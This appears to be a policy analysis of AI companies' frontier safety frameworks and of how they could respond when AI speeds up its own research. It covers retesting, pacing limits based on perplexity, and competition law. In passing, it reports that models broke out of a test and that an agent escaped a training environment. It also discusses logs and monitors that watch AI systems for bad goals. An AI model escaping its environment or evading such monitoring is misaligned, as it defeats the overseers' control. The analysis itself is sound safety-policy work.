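At its AI research threshold, Anthropic plans to research security that could stop the best-resourced attackers and to keep central logs of all critical AI development work. AI systems would search the logs for security threats, for worrying behaviour by staff or other AI systems, and for training that conflicts with Claude's published principles. The company also plans to assess regularly whether its models have bad goals and to improve how it tests its filters against jailbreaks. It had launched the security projects by April and declared the jailbreak goal met in October.

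Apart from the jailbreak testing, these measures mainly guard against theft and sabotage. Anthropic would not learn from any of them how much closer the biological or cyber dangers have come.

Anthropic also promises an outside review of a Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the report's conclusions. The reviewer sees almost everything, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. In November the company relied on the pace it expected, and judged that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic may therefore have met the threshold without having a model that requires the review. In practice, METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's reports.

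Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and it would wait until its own were at least as good. Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies have similar capabilities and some are less careful than others. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve any report that justified continuing partly by citing the risks from competitors.

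OpenAI requires stronger security at the High level for self-improvement. At the High level for cyber, it also requires safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use. It is odd that the self-improvement category lacks this requirement, because a model that speeds up AI research will do most of that work inside the company. A separate rule partly fills the gap by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model rated High in any category can also act autonomously for long periods. The new rating probably added little for GPT-6.2 Astra, since OpenAI had already rated the first Astra model Critical for cyber.

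At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully raise overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

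Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection of model weights at its AI research thresholds and keeps the option of testing more often if progress speeds up. That option is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to linking the pace of research to tests for other dangers. No framework requires a company that crosses an AI research threshold to run new biological or cyber tests, test more often or widen its margins.

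Since its November determination, Anthropic's most visible changes have been in what it publishes about the pace of AI development. In December it released data on its models' progress, and it still plans to produce a framework on pace by 15 January 2027. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive dated November, pairs principles for legislation with a list of steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

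### Retesting for the other dangers

The least demanding response to crossing an AI research threshold would be to run a full round of biological, cyber and autonomy tests, which takes about a month. On the multiplier view, a company needs to do this because its earlier forecasts were based on the old pace of AI progress. People who would rather test for each danger directly should not object either.

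In Anthropic's case, an automatic retest would have added little, because the company published biological results for Mythos 5.2 the day before it told investors about the threshold. The rule would matter more if a company crossed the threshold between releases, while only its own staff were using its strongest model. Anthropic's current policy would let it wait until such a model's release to publish a biological analysis.

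Retesting could reassure people too much, because a good result applies only to the current model and faster research brings the next one sooner. If AI systems helped write or grade the tests, people who don't depend on the company's models would have to repeat some of them.

### Shorter intervals and wider margins

A company could instead change its whole testing schedule. A simple rule would divide the time between tests by the speed-up in progress, so a company progressing twice as fast would test twice as often. The multiplier view supports this rule because the amount of progress between tests would stay the same.

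Choosing the speed-up is difficult. METR's different analyses of Anthropic's index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, which would shorten a six-month testing interval to anywhere from five and a half months to two. A company that disliked testing could pick the low figure. The high figure is safer, but a company that needs a month for each round would spend half its time testing. The rule should also lengthen the interval when progress slows, or staff will run unnecessary tests and press to abolish the rule.

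Testing more often suits cyber, where tests are fairly quick. It helps less in biology, where laboratory trials are slow, so a wider safety margin works better there. A wider margin means the company applies safeguards to some models that turn out to be harmless. Neither change does much about the direct dangers of automated research, since a company could test for hacking ability every week and still lose track of how its models improve.

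### Building the next safeguards early

OpenAI promises to begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. A company that accepted the multiplier argument could extend this rule by treating a crossing in AI research as a sign that models will soon cross the other thresholds too. It would then start work on the next level of protection against biological, cyber and autonomy dangers at the same time.

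This would be expensive. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, stressed how much effort the company's existing protections took. He also thinks level 5 security on RAND's scale isn't currently possible. Companies can't do everything at once, so they would do best to start with security against states, which probably takes longest.

AI companies can also build a safeguard without turning it on. Anthropic could finish a stricter set of biological filters now and turn them on when test results show they are needed. An unused filter takes staff time, but an active one also blocks legitimate scientists, perhaps for years if models' biological abilities improve slowly. The main risk of building early is that the company prepares for the wrong attack.

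People who think automated research is dangerous in itself would instead spend the money on logs, limits on what AI systems can access, and staff who understand the research well enough to check it. Anthropic already plans similar measures. They would still be useful if the speed-up faded, which is less true of safeguards a company builds early only because it expects other dangers to arrive soon.

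### Telling people outside the company

Everyone who takes automated research seriously has a reason to want outsiders told when a threshold is crossed. Hospitals and software maintainers need to know that they have less time to prepare, and people worried about loss of control or concentrated power will want someone independent to check the research.

A useful notice could be short. The company could give its estimate of the speed-up in AI progress, with a range, and say which dangers it expects to approach fastest and when it will next test for them. It could do this without explaining how it trains its models.

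Publishing the evidence behind the estimate is harder, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. When OpenAI published some of its progress data in November, Pachocki wrote that this took "some consideration" because competitors could see more clearly where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Giving the evidence to a government body or an independent evaluator in confidence would avoid most of this problem.

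OpenAI wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models and prioritize monitoring progress towards recursive self-improvement. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* says the plan would let CAISI recommend safeguards, not approve or block a model's release. CAISI could therefore learn that a company had doubled its pace of AI research and have no power to slow it, though it could still warn other agencies. Notifying a government could also backfire if it responded by pushing its own companies to move faster.

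### Earlier thresholds

All these responses would do more good if they began before a company's progress had doubled. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding consequences.

Until February 2026, GovAI explains, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped that threshold two weeks after writing that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. The threshold was hard to measure, so dropping it was not simply evasion, but the company lost an early warning just as it was becoming relevant.

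Companies might be more willing to admit crossing an early threshold if doing so led only to retesting and a notice to governments. GovAI reports that one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite was that demanding requirements at each threshold had given it an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

A threshold at 1.5 times the old pace would be crossed earlier but would be no easier to measure. If an estimate of 1.5 were proportionally as uncertain as METR's figure of 1.9, the true speed-up could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.3, a range that includes no speed-up. An estimate that uncertain would justify running tests but not halting development.

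A company's decision is easier to observe than a rate of progress. Anthropic's Risk Reports must already cover any internal model that the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The day a company starts using a model this way could serve as a threshold, because its managers have to approve the computing power. This threshold would especially suit people worried about direct dangers, since it marks when humans step back, however fast the research is going. A company could avoid the threshold by keeping one person nominally in charge, so the rule would have to specify how much that person must check.

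### Slowing development

The most expensive response is to slow down. In the running example, returning to the old pace would cut the time people are exposed to the pathogen from twenty-one months to twelve. Only holding the model back until the defences are ready in month 30 would remove the exposure.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. This is close to the multiplier argument, since the danger he describes comes from safeguards falling behind. For the same reason, he adds that people must use the extra time wisely. A year's pause in which nobody patched any software, for example, would only postpone the danger.

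In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published the same month, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane wrote that if a company couldn't meet a safety standard without slowing capability growth, the safety standard should come first.

On 30 November OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, an article by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how much superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

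Altman and Brockman's first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki reported in September that OpenAI's main monitoring method was becoming less reliable, so the company might already be near such a limit. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

A limit on capability fits the multiplier view better than the view that automated research is itself dangerous. It would hold back models that cross biological or cyber thresholds, but a company could still hand all its research to models below the limit. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI says it wants to build an automated AI researcher while finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. The requirement that people can monitor the models helps keep them in the loop,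 provided it also covers the models doing the research.

A pause can also add risk later. Companies would probably keep buying computers during it, and researchers would keep having ideas. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, compute triples in a year, so the first training run after a year's pause could use three times as much compute as the last one before it, and would also draw on whatever the researchers had learned. Small steps with tests between them would be safer than a long wait followed by one large step.

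### Perplexity as a limit

Companies that agree to a limit need a way to measure how close they are to it. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pachocki had proposed perplexity a week before Altman and Brockman's article. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss. They measure this loss after a model's initial training on text but before the later stages that teach the model to write code or follow instructions.

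Pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms as well as computing power. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought this made it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Loss also lets researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a company could learn it was near a limit before finishing the model.

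According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, the models would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current loss. At the new rate they would take less than four months, so the companies would have to agree on the next limit almost as soon as they had agreed on the first.

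The seven-fold rise doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming dangerous seven times as fast, because a fall in loss doesn't translate directly into months of progress towards a biological or cyber threshold. OpenAI also measured the loss on text from its own codebase, which may be a good test of programming ability but a poor one of laboratory skill.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he objected to basing a limit on loss. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after the initial training that loss measures.

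The last objection is the most serious for safety, because a limit that encouraged more reinforcement learning could make models harder to control. OpenAI interrupted that stage of training in August after its models had broken out of a test. A company could also game the measure by training a model to predict text slightly worse while keeping the skills it cared about.

In a November forum post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 per cent as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did for the best of these models overall, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held at the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

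That would still be a large effect. The table applies his figures to a company that has doubled its pace and would have reached a danger threshold in 18 months at its old pace.

| Share of progress that continues under the limit | Pace compared with the old one | Wait for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (no limit) | 2× | 9 months |
| 75 per cent | 1.5× | 12 months |
| 52 per cent | 1.04× | 17 months |
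| 35 per cent | 0.7× | 26 months |

On the central estimate, a perplexity limit would cancel almost all of the doubling. The actual benefit would probably be smaller, because companies would move people and computers to work the limit didn't cover. A limit would therefore need a second measure that covers later training, such as a capabilities index or tests for dangerous abilities.

### Competitors and competition law

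Any company that slows alone risks losing its lead to a less careful one. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training environment, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". GovAI agrees with Anthropic that this problem is real, but notes that a pause would also credibly signal that the company thought the risks serious, and could push others to act. A Risk Report that called the risk unacceptable would have less effect than a pause if the company carried on.

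Critics suspect the leaders' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal, but their support doesn't show whether it would benefit anyone else.

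The strength of this objection depends on the kind of limit. If every company slowed by the same proportion, the leader would keep its lead for longer. A fixed ceiling would shrink the lead, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait. If the leader were six months ahead and needed longer than that to prove its safeguards, its rival would catch up. A leader that supports a ceiling is therefore giving something up, unless its advantage lies in something the ceiling doesn't measure.

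Competition law is a separate obstacle. Antitrust law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and customers could reasonably argue that delaying a better model leaves them with a worse product. In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt common limits individually, which may carry less legal risk than the agreement between companies that Altman and Brockman speak of. Safety is a good reason to cooperate, but a court would also want to know why the companies needed to coordinate their speed as well as their safeguards.

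Legislation would largely avoid the antitrust problem because companies would be obeying a law, not a private agreement. Lehane wants Congress to set mandatory requirements for the few companies that build the most capable models, and wants the industry to start a voluntary effort meanwhile, "with or without government support". The voluntary effort is more open to an antitrust challenge. A national law also wouldn't apply to developers in other countries. Lehane expects models from around the world, including ones anyone can download, to approach today's best, and Amodei worries that holding back would leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Both concerns support OpenAI's call for compatible international standards, but these would take much longer to negotiate than a limit between a few companies.

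An independent evaluator could make a limit easier to enforce in the meantime. It could measure each company's models on a secret collection of text and tell the companies only whether they had reached the limit. Companies couldn't train on the secret text, and they wouldn't have to exchange sensitive data with one another. The evaluator would still need access to unreleased models. It would also need to test the finished models, because reinforcement learning could carry a company's models past a danger threshold while the company stayed under the limit.
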